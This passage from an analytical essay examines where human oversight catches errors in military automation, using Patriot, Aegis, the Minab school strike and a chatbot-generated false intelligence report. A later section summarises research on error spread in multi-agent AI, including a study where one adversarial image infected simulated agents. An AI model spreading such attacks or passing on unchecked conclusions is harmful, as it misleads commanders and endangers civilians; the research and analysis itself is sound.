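The software also reflected an old judgement about which errors were worse. According to Breaking Defense, much of the software came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear warheads in the upper atmosphere. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would be hostile, and one missed warhead could kill millions, so it made sense to fire on slight evidence. But the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, and the threat was much smaller. In the terms of the white van formula, the Patriot's limit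 was far too low. Neither the Army's leaders nor the crews understood this. The crews could not have worked it out in the one minute they had, but the people who approved the software had years to do so.

After the Tornado was shot down, the Army tried to put people in control. It placed the launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode so that it could keep tracking threats. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion level told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending them to prepare to fire. The launchers reconnected to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and ordered them to fire. White died under a rule that senior officers had introduced to prevent such deaths. How well such a rule works depends on how well the people who write it understand the software.

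The field tier had already noticed parts of the problem, but the people who could correct it had not acted. Tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that attack radars, and exercises had revealed weaknesses in how it identified friendly aircraft. Pilots were afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Ding recounts that Pentagon reviewers in 2005 were "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

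The Patriot can also miss threats. In 1991 one failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Its computer's timing became less precise the longer it ran without a restart. The engineers knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they assumed no crew would run the computer for so long. The crews knew how long they ran it but didn't know this was dangerous. Either group could have prevented the failure with the other's information.

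### The Navy trusted its people more

The Navy's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles from ships, has automatic and manual modes much like the Patriot's. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Navy and the Army used these modes.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, and critics said training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, which encouraged the automation bias that psychologists have also found in experiments. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and taught them that parts of the system were prone to fail. Much of each crew's attitude to automation therefore came from people above it.

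The Navy's approach did not prevent the worst accident. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and the decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and took it for a fighter.

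Two services can use similar machines very differently, but the comparison does not show which policy is safer. Kahn and colleagues give no accident rates, and the disasters took place 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile also has good reason to let the computer act quickly.

Navy policy could also push sailors towards firing. In a 1991 training manual, three years after the airliner was shot down, the Navy told crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct electronic identification. Like the Safeguard software, this instruction settled in advance which error to risk, which was the hardest part of the decision left to the human crews.

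A more recent Aegis case shows what a headquarters can miss. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another because its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. Nobody died. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and the data link between ships and jets had been failing for weeks. The cruiser's carrier strike group had left the identification faults essentially unaddressed.

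The cruiser's crew could see an unknown contact on the screen, but the group's staff was better placed to connect faults across several ships and aircraft. The staff could have prioritized repairs or kept friendly jets further from the cruiser. Janes reports that the Navy also cited too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, which roughly means that sailors did not challenge a decision strongly enough. The Navy then spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

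### Faults that began with the purchase

The crew of the Vincennes had correct data, but their display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, sailors had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper, while fighting a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for an altitude-change indicator in the 1970s. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about the issue.

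A reused track number may also have misled the crew. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who looked up the old number would have seen data for that aircraft, which was descending. If so, everyone who used the old number would have got the same wrong answer, and a second sailor's agreement would have been weak evidence that the airliner was descending.

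Ding argues that the American military's method of buying software was an underlying cause of the Vincennes disaster, the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. Under the "waterfall" method, the military writes its requirements first, the contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will operate it test it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis requirements in one meeting of a few hours. On the McCain, crews regularly switched off the touch screens to avoid steering the ship by accident. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

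In the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, by contrast, the Air Force planned flights with software from its own development team, Kessel Run, which worked with users throughout. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours with the users' help. This shows that developers can respond quickly to problems in the field, but one 17-day operation provides little evidence about safety over many years.

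*Machine Failing* argues persuasively that official inquiries start too late. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. The argument that the waterfall method makes accidents more likely is weaker. Ding examines three accidents and one success, all American, and does not count the systems that the military bought in the same way and used without a disaster. The accidents also had other causes, including tired sailors on the McCain and an inexperienced crew on the Vincennes. Nobody can be sure that a better display would have saved the airliner.

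If Ding is right, oversight at the strategic tier has to begin with the contract. The officials who buy a system should have its future users try early versions under realistic pressure, and should reserve enough money and time to change the design afterwards. They also need a way to hear from users later. Setting a careful error limit is the wrong focus for a minister if people can't read the system's display.

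### Matching errors to tiers

The hospital study and the military cases suggest the following division.

| Tier | Errors it is placed to catch | Errors it is likely to miss | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | A wrong order that conflicts with the scene; an alarm that makes no sense | Its own last-second mistakes; faults in data it cannot check | Nurses; Petrov; the Vincennes |
| Operational | Outdated records, if it has a second source; faults that recur across units | A change at the scene after approval; errors in a source that everyone uses | The Gettysburg's strike group |
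| Strategic, including buyers of systems | A bad default; the wrong balance between wrong actions and missed threats; a poor design | The single case; problems that users never report | The Patriots; Aegis displays |

The table lists opportunities to catch errors, and people often missed them. Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both worked close to the sensors and had minutes to decide. Petrov doubted a false warning, while the crew misread correct data. A person in that position can catch an error, but we can't tell from the position alone how likely they are to do so.

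The evidence is also uneven across the tiers. For the field tier, the hospital study has a known number of errors and a count of those that staff caught. Medicine differs from war, but these figures are better evidence than any single famous incident. The evidence for the strategic tier comes from inquiries and from engineers who looked back after something had gone wrong. The operational tier has the weakest evidence. The Gettysburg's strike group missed an opportunity to catch an error, and successes, such as a headquarters removing a clinic from its target list, are rarely publicized. The case for checking at this tier rests mostly on what its staff can know.

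Most of the military cases are wrong actions, because shooting down a friendly jet leads to an inquiry, while a missed threat often leaves no record unless it kills someone, as at Dhahran. Successful catches are even harder to find, and the public learned about Petrov only years later. A handful of cases can show that an error is possible at a tier but not how common it is there, so the tiers shouldn't be ranked by counting disasters.

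*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American F-16 went down in the Middle East on 4 December 2026 after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected and survived. The investigation is still open, and its report would be more useful than most if it covered what the other crew saw, what headquarters knew about both flights, and who chose the settings of the equipment meant to tell them apart.

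## Where errors spread and grow

The damage from an uncaught error depends partly on how many actions rely on it. An operator who misreads a screen usually spoils one action, while a wrong rule, threshold or database entry spoils every action that relies on it until someone notices. This amplification is a reason to check the upper tiers closely, even if people there make fewer mistakes.

Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, and each crew independently has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong building. It should expect about ten wrong strikes, and will nearly always get between 3 and 18. Now suppose the crews never err, but a new rule for converting map coordinates has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, in which case every strike hits the wrong building. The average is still ten, but 99 campaigns out of 100 will have no wrong strikes and the other will have 1,000.

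In practice someone would notice the fault well before the thousandth bomb. The number of wrong actions is roughly the number of actions per day, times the share the fault affects, times the days until someone corrects it. A fault that affects 5 percent of 40 daily strikes causes 18 wrong strikes if it lasts nine days. If new software lets the same headquarters order 400 strikes a day, and people still need nine days to find the fault, it causes 180. Faster planning therefore increases the number of wrong actions each hidden fault causes, unless the organisation also finds faults faster.

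Corrections spread in the same way. One change to the coordinate rule prevents the error in every later strike, whereas reducing the crews' slips requires retraining every crew. But an error that affects only one action can still be terrible, as when the crew of the Vincennes misidentified one aircraft and killed 290 people.

A local error is often easier to stop, though. When the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a missile, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Soon someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The people under fire could talk to the people firing, which few victims of a bad target list can do.

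### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, that changed between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had a website or similar online presence for years. It is a real case of the situation that the earlier sections illustrated with a hypothetical clinic.

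Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, The New York Times (2026) gave Iranian officials' figure of at least 175, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Missile counts also differ, with the UN mission counting two and Just Security three.

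Almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a Pentagon plan to withhold the report until after the November elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published any findings or announced a release date. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

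The earliest known chance to prevent the strike came in 2019, when an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Commanders never saw the note. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but none of them updated the database.

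That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The analyst's unread note concerned one building, but the missing connection affects every note anyone writes in those systems, and nobody outside the government knows how many other notes describe a school, a clinic or a block of flats. Analysts can't fix this themselves because it takes money and a decision from the strategic tier.

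At the operational tier, officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times. Just Security places the failure in target development, the second of the six targeting phases. The error then grew with each step that relied on it. An officer estimating civilian deaths for a building labeled as naval will come up with a low number, and a lawyer reviewing that file will see a lawful target with few expected deaths. The final file may have held several documents that supported the strike, all based on the same outdated label.

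Headquarters can use target vetting to catch such errors, but American doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

CNN's reporting in July was more damaging. According to The New Arab's account of it, three sources said that the platform staff used to develop targets repeatedly warned them to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". The sources considered this a direct cause of the strike. If they are right, the decision to ignore the warnings was a kind of rule, because it presumably applied to other targets with old data as well as to the school. None of the accounts includes the number of other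 targets, which would help in judging the people involved. Ignoring the warnings was reckless if the platform flagged only twelve targets. But it might have flagged most of the list, given that some American target data for Syria had been 10 or 20 years old. In that case, the warnings would have been little help in deciding which targets to worry about, and more of the blame would belong to whoever let the records go out of date.

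The strategic tier had also removed people whose job was to look for civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and assigned about 200 people to it. ProPublica reports that about 90 percent of the effort was gone by the start of the war. Central Command's team of ten had shrunk to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Under the abandoned plan, such teams would have started mapping civilian life around possible targets months ahead and updated the no-strike list. Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, said no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike.

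The claim that the programme could have made a difference comes mainly from its former members, who have an obvious interest in saying so. Still, it is plausible. The school had appeared on public maps since at least 2013, and ten people with three months to prepare could have spent about half a day on each of 1,000 targets. Critics of the programme had argued that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate. But those existing procedures failed to screen out the school.

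The speed of the campaign limited what anyone could learn from the first mistakes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the CSIS figure given earlier, and more than 3,000 in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the school came to be hit. That would be quick in an ordinary campaign, but here the discovery probably came after thousands of strikes, any of which could have relied on equally old data.

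The remaining tier, the field, had hardly anyone in it. The school day had begun, and Just Security estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. A pilot overhead with a good camera might have seen some of them, but the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from a distant ship whose crew sees only coordinates. When a headquarters chooses a cruise missile, it also decides that nobody will look at the target in the last minute, so the target needs a better check beforehand than one assigned to a pilot.

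After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved the surviving children to a prayer room and called their parents. The second missile hit that room. An inquiry should establish, among other things, whether anyone at headquarters had a chance to reconsider between the two missiles or had programmed them all in advance.

### Whether AI was to blame

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blamed human error for the bombing, based on interviews with former officials and people familiar with it. Many critics had blamed AI within days, because reporters had already revealed that the military used Maven and Anthropic's Claude in the campaign. But Albergotti reported that the military mostly used AI at the time to identify unknown or moving targets, and the base was a fixed site on a list that people had compiled over decades. Human analysts missed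 the new walls and the separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed the public information about the school or failed to record it. Software might have done better, since an internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school.

An early Washington Post story, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also gave an intelligence error on the target list as the probable cause. Albergotti's account of the error's origin still looks right. Nobody has produced evidence that a model invented the target or misidentified children as sailors.

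Later reports complicate the rest of his case. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven used the outdated record and recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Just Security had warned in the spring that software might have "laundered" the old label, making it seem better supported by analysis than it was. An officer who finds a site near the top of a ranked list may reasonably assume that something has checked the record's age.

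The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* makes the related criticism that using old data would be a failure to configure the system properly, since platforms of this kind can flag how recent their data is and prompt staff to obtain newer images. CNN's account suggests something worse, that the warnings appeared and people overrode them. Both could be true of different parts of the system, and only the inquiry's records would settle the question.

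The best evidence that speed mattered is the claim about expediency. The best evidence against it is that several people reviewed the building in the years before the war, presumably without pressure to supply targets for a campaign, and still left the entry unchanged. A slower first day might have produced the same strike a week later. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because target planners had identified the wrong building, partly because of outdated maps and databases. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had raised doubts before the attack, but they did not stop it. The 2019 note failed to stop the Minab strike in a similar way 27 years later. AI appears to have increased the volume of targets at Minab and given a false impression that the list was up to date.

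David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but witnesses at the September hearing that Oliverio covered told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

Blaming humans also does not settle how serious their fault was. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake", because the law requires all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Just Security thought that the evidence known in the spring did not establish the intent that a war crime requires, and considered a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. The warnings that CNN later reported strengthen the case for dereliction, but they are weaker evidence of intent, because someone warned that data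 is old may still not know that the building is a school.

### What has changed since

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The targeting process also uses more public information, and staff must do more to refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

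These changes are sensible, and an automated search would very likely have found the school. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it detects that a barracks has become a kindergarten, that finding may stay inside Maven, just as the analyst's note stayed inside the surveillance tool, and another command with different software may keep using the old entry. Someone needs to be responsible for getting each correction into the authoritative databases by a deadline.

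More flags also do little if staff can ignore them. A stronger rule would automatically take any target with old evidence off the list until a named officer re-verifies it. The commander could waive the rule in writing for a particular target. The risk is that some of the suspended entries would be real launchers, which might fire on the first day of a war. A government could accept that risk for warehouses and exempt missile sites, and that kind of decision belongs at the strategic tier.

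An enemy who knows that the Americans consult public online maps can label a barracks as a school. If a map labels a target as civilian, a person should therefore review the target with a new image rather than remove it because of the label alone, and such a review would have been enough at Minab.

### A chatbot's answer becomes an intelligence report

Errors can also begin near the bottom of a hierarchy and grow as they move up. In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered that the report was wrong. CNN first reported the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources.

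Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

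The analyst worked for a headquarters but was doing field-tier work, a single task close to the raw evidence. A mistake about one cargo should have stayed small, but it grew because each reader further up had less reason to doubt it. The analyst could see that a chatbot had produced the answer, but the next reader saw an official document in the usual format, which military decision-makers are used to trusting. By the time someone ordered aircraft into the air, people were treating the cargo as a known fact and deciding how to board the ship.

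Using two kinds of source may have made matters worse, because a report that rests on both public records and intercepted messages looks as if each confirms the other. If one chatbot read both and joined them into a story, the two sources count as only one opinion. A reader can't tell whether the sources really confirm each other unless the report shows which source each sentence came from.

Analysts have misread manifests without using software, and some of those mistakes also reached commanders. The newer danger comes from using software to format reports. A report by a hurried or inexperienced analyst used to look like one, which warned the reader, but software now gives every report the same polish. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence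 agencies. The sources also worried that pressure for speed would lead analysts to accept a chatbot's conclusions without checking them.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says only that the military called off the operation once officials had found the chatbot's mistake. The accounts don't explain what made the officials look again or identify who they were. They might have been lawyers, planners at Central Command, intelligence staff in Washington or the commander of the boarding party. If a routine review before every boarding caught the mistake, the system worked, although late. But if one person happened to question the report, the next flawed report may get through. So this case is not evidence for placing oversight at any particular tier.

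CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer its questions. One source called the report "entirely false", which is a claim about the cargo, and said it "almost started a war", which is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted.

Two easy rules would have helped. A report could state in its first line which conclusions came from AI, and it could include the original evidence so that a sceptical reader could check the manifest. The military would also need to track who received each report, because the false one had circulated widely and cancelling an operation doesn't correct what recipients have on file about the ship.

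### When the next checker is also a machine

In both cases there were people between the steps, even if they mostly passed the error along. Armies and companies are now connecting AI agents directly to each other. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as search engines. One agent might pick out possible launchers, a second might turn them into a plan, and a third might steer the drones.

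*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors spread in different arrangements of agents. It tested 180 combinations of arrangement, model and task. The tasks were financial analysis, web search, planning in a game world and routine office work. Each arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on how much text it could read and write, so a team could not outperform a single agent just by doing more work.

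| Arrangement | How it works | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, but agents also talk to each other | 5.1 |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss the task as equals | 7.8 |
| Independent | Agents work alone and nobody cross-checks before the results are merged | 17.2 |

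The last column compares each arrangement with a single agent. The factor of 17 can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already failed far more than one task in 17. The ranking is more useful than the exact factors. A coordinator that checks the work contains errors much better than a system that merges all the agents' results unchecked, but even the best team amplified errors more than a single agent did.

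Teams still helped with some jobs. On financial analysis, where agents could examine separate questions in parallel, a coordinated team performed about 81 percent better than a single agent. In the planning game, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. As a rough guide, an army could give many agents under a coordinator the job of searching old records for signs that a building has changed use, because that work divides up well. Working out the order of an air campaign, in which each strike depends on the last, might go better with one agent and a person who checks its work. The fixed budget put teams at a disadvantage, since splitting it left each agent less room to reason. An army could use a larger budget, and models have also improved a great deal since 2025.

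Those errors arose by themselves, but *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang and colleagues, first posted in 2024) studied errors that were planted deliberately. The experiment corrupted an agent, or altered its messages, in six existing systems used for coding, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Some systems passed work down a chain, others worked as a flat group, and in the rest one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in the systems with a director, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent in the other two kinds. Letting agents challenge each other's output, or adding an agent to inspect messages, repaired up to 96 percent of the planted errors.

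Both studies favour a hierarchy, but a hierarchy helps when the fault lies with a subordinate whom the director can correct. If the director is at fault, its instructions spread the error to every subordinate, so anyone who tests such a system should also corrupt the top agent and report that result separately. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in seven agent systems into 14 types. More than two-fifths of the failures came from how people had designed the system or specified the task, which is a reason to worry about errors at the top. About a third came from agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and the rest came from weak checking at the end.

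An enemy can spread errors on purpose. *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) simulated a million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept images in memory. One altered image, given to one agent, made nearly all of them behave harmfully within 27 to 31 rounds of conversation. The fastest possible spread, with every affected agent corrupting a new one each round, would have taken 20 rounds. The agents all used the same small model, which is now long out of date. A mixed force of newer models would be harder to infect, but a drone fleet often runs just one model.

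The effect of adding tiers of AI depends mostly on what share of incoming errors each tier catches. Suppose the software at each tier introduces errors into 2 percent of the items it handles and catches half of the errors that reach it. The share of items with errors is 2 percent after one tier, 3 percent after two and 3.5 percent after three, and it never exceeds 4 percent. If the software catches only a tenth of incoming errors, the shares are 2, 3.8 and 5.4 percent, and they keep rising towards 20 percent. In general, the limit is a/c, where a is the share of items into which each tier introduces errors and c is the share of incoming errors it catches.

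c is therefore the figure to measure before connecting two tiers. It may be low for reasons unrelated to how capable the software is. Designers usually want the drone's software to follow the plan it receives, and software that reliably follows plans will rarely check whether they make sense. The planning software may likewise treat an intelligence report as fact, as the officers did with the Chinese ship. And if both tiers run the same model, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. An army can measure c by planting the same kind of errors it would use to test its officers.

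Where c is low, a scarce human reviewer is most useful at the handover after which an error would affect the most actions. Between the planning agent and the drones, that means checking the plan before it goes to twelve aircraft at once. The reviewer should see the evidence and its dates along with the planning agent's conclusion, or they will be in the same position as the Minab reviewers. When reports go up the hierarchy, the reviewer should check the handover where a single report can set forces moving. For the Chinese ship, that would have meant reading the manifest before the aircraft took off.

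## Whether people at each tier have the time and attention to oversee

A reviewer at the right handover still needs time to read the evidence. At 1,000 targets a day, roughly the American pace on the first day of the war with Iran, one officer working around the clock has 1.4 minutes for each target. Ten officers have 14 minutes each, which may be enough to find a recent satellite image and notice a playground in it. But keeping all ten desks staffed takes at least 20 people, even if they work twelve-hour shifts with no days off.

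Software tends to shrink staffs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding that twenty people using Maven performed about as well as an American targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of the 2,000 were probably not checking targets, but a clerk who retypes an address might notice that it belongs to a school. Eliminating the clerk's job removes that chance to notice.

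People have more time for each target if they review only those that software flags as doubtful. If it flags a tenth of them, one officer has 14 minutes for each and ten officers have almost two and a half hours. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 targets are bad. An officer with 1.4 minutes for each target might catch 20 percent of the bad ones, or ten. If the 100 flagged targets include 40 of the bad ones, and 14 minutes is enough to catch 80 percent of those, the same officer catches 32. But if the software flags only ten of the bad targets, the officer catches eight, fewer than by reviewing the whole list. The 20 and 80 percent catch rates are guesses. A headquarters should measure how many of the bad targets the software flags before it stops reviewing the rest.

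Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them is a safer filter, because it doesn't rely on software to recognise its own mistakes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an action could be undone when deciding what an AI agent could do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, while a person previews or approves high-impact ones such as payments and deletions. Suppose a headquarters' software proposes 5,000 actions a day, and 4,000 of them only redirect a drone or request an image. If one officer skips those, the time available for each remaining action rises from 17 seconds to 86. The remaining 1,000 are all strikes, so the filter can't reduce the load further. It also misses some serious errors, because a redirected drone can be called back but may already have left a road that a launcher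 is using.

These filters do little for a crew in the field, whose time to decide is limited by what the target does. Time is less of a constraint at the strategic tier, where one decision covers many strikes. A minister who spends two hours a month on an error limit that governs 30,000 strikes spends only a quarter of a second per strike, but every strike benefits from the full two hours. The minister's difficulty is knowing enough to use that time well.

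### What automation leaves people to do

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that automation can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. *What to Automate* (2013) explains that the stage is separate from the level of automation, which is how much control the machine has. At the choosing stage, for example, a program with a low level of automation might list every available weapon. One with a higher level would recommend a single weapon, and one with the highest would pick one without asking.

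The stages resemble the tiers, since headquarters choose targets and field crews strike them. But each tier goes through all four stages.

| Stage | Field | Operational | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Point a camera at moving vehicles | Search old records for depots | Collect error reports from every unit |
| Analysing it | Label a vehicle as a launcher | Work out which depots supply which launchers | Estimate the civilian harm from a campaign |
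| Choosing | Recommend a strike | Rank the targets | Recommend an error limit |
| Acting | Release the weapon | Send the list to the squadrons | Install the new limit on every drone |

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. When the automation failed, people who had been using more of it generally did worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. This suggests letting software find and analyse the evidence while officers pick the targets, though a tool that gives staff a ranked list already does part of the choosing.

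More recent work on air traffic control is consistent with this. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people supervise software that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. People with less automation stepped in faster than people with more. However, *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises research by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who found that performance was best at low to intermediate levels of automation and that fully manual control also hurt it.

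Jamieson and Skraaning, who also study automation, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple ones. Because a wartime headquarters is complex, the meta-analysis is a good reason to test one with its software switched off, but it would not predict the result reliably.

Some jobs are also better left to the machine. The U.S. Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better and a pilot's corrections make crashes more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue that placing a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce risk and can overload people already under stress. But catapult launches are much alike,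 and the Navy has enough experience with them to know whether to trust the pilot or the computer. Nobody has published comparable records for target lists.

### One person and many drones

In the field, oversight increasingly means one person watching several machines. The incident commander's ratio of five subordinates is little help here, but robotics researchers use a simple estimate called fan-out:

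fan-out = (time a machine works alone + time it then needs from a person) / time it needs from a person

If a drone can search alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can look after (10 + 2)/2, or six, drones. The hypothetical unit with twelve drones would need two people. A contractor could raise the number of drones per person to eleven by cutting the attention each drone gets to one minute, but the easiest way to do that is for the person to look less carefully.

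The formula also assumes that the drones report one at a time. If a convoy passes and four drones report possible launchers at once, the fourth waits six minutes for an answer, and by then the launcher it reported may have fired or left.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* tested 38 people who each worked with a team of software agents to identify targets. People correctly identified significantly more targets when the agents needed their consent (in-the-loop control) or acted unless vetoed (on-the-loop control) than when they did the work manually. The level of autonomy also affected their workload and, more strongly, their stress. *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* describes another experiment, in which people supervised several robots at three levels of automation. A moderate level improved performance and higher levels made people disengage, but the best level seemed to vary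 from person to person. An army that fixes one ratio of drones to operators will therefore overload some people and bore others.

Supervisors also need to know when a machine is not working properly. Suppose seaweed fouls the propeller of an uncrewed boat that is holding its position against a current. The software adds engine power to compensate, so the screen shows the boat where it should be until the engine reaches its limit and the boat drifts away. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use a similar example to argue that software should alert people when it is compensating for a problem. Without such alerts, someone watching six boats may see them all in position and pay less attention.

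### Who follows a wrong answer

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change theirs.

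People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after advice from an AI. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. The least experienced were wary, while those who knew a little seem to have trusted AI too readily. If that is right, an officer who has just finished a short course may need closer supervision than one who has never used the software.

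However, few participants were at the top of that scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was also often sensible, because participants had identified only about half of the practice aircraft correctly and the advice was sometimes right.

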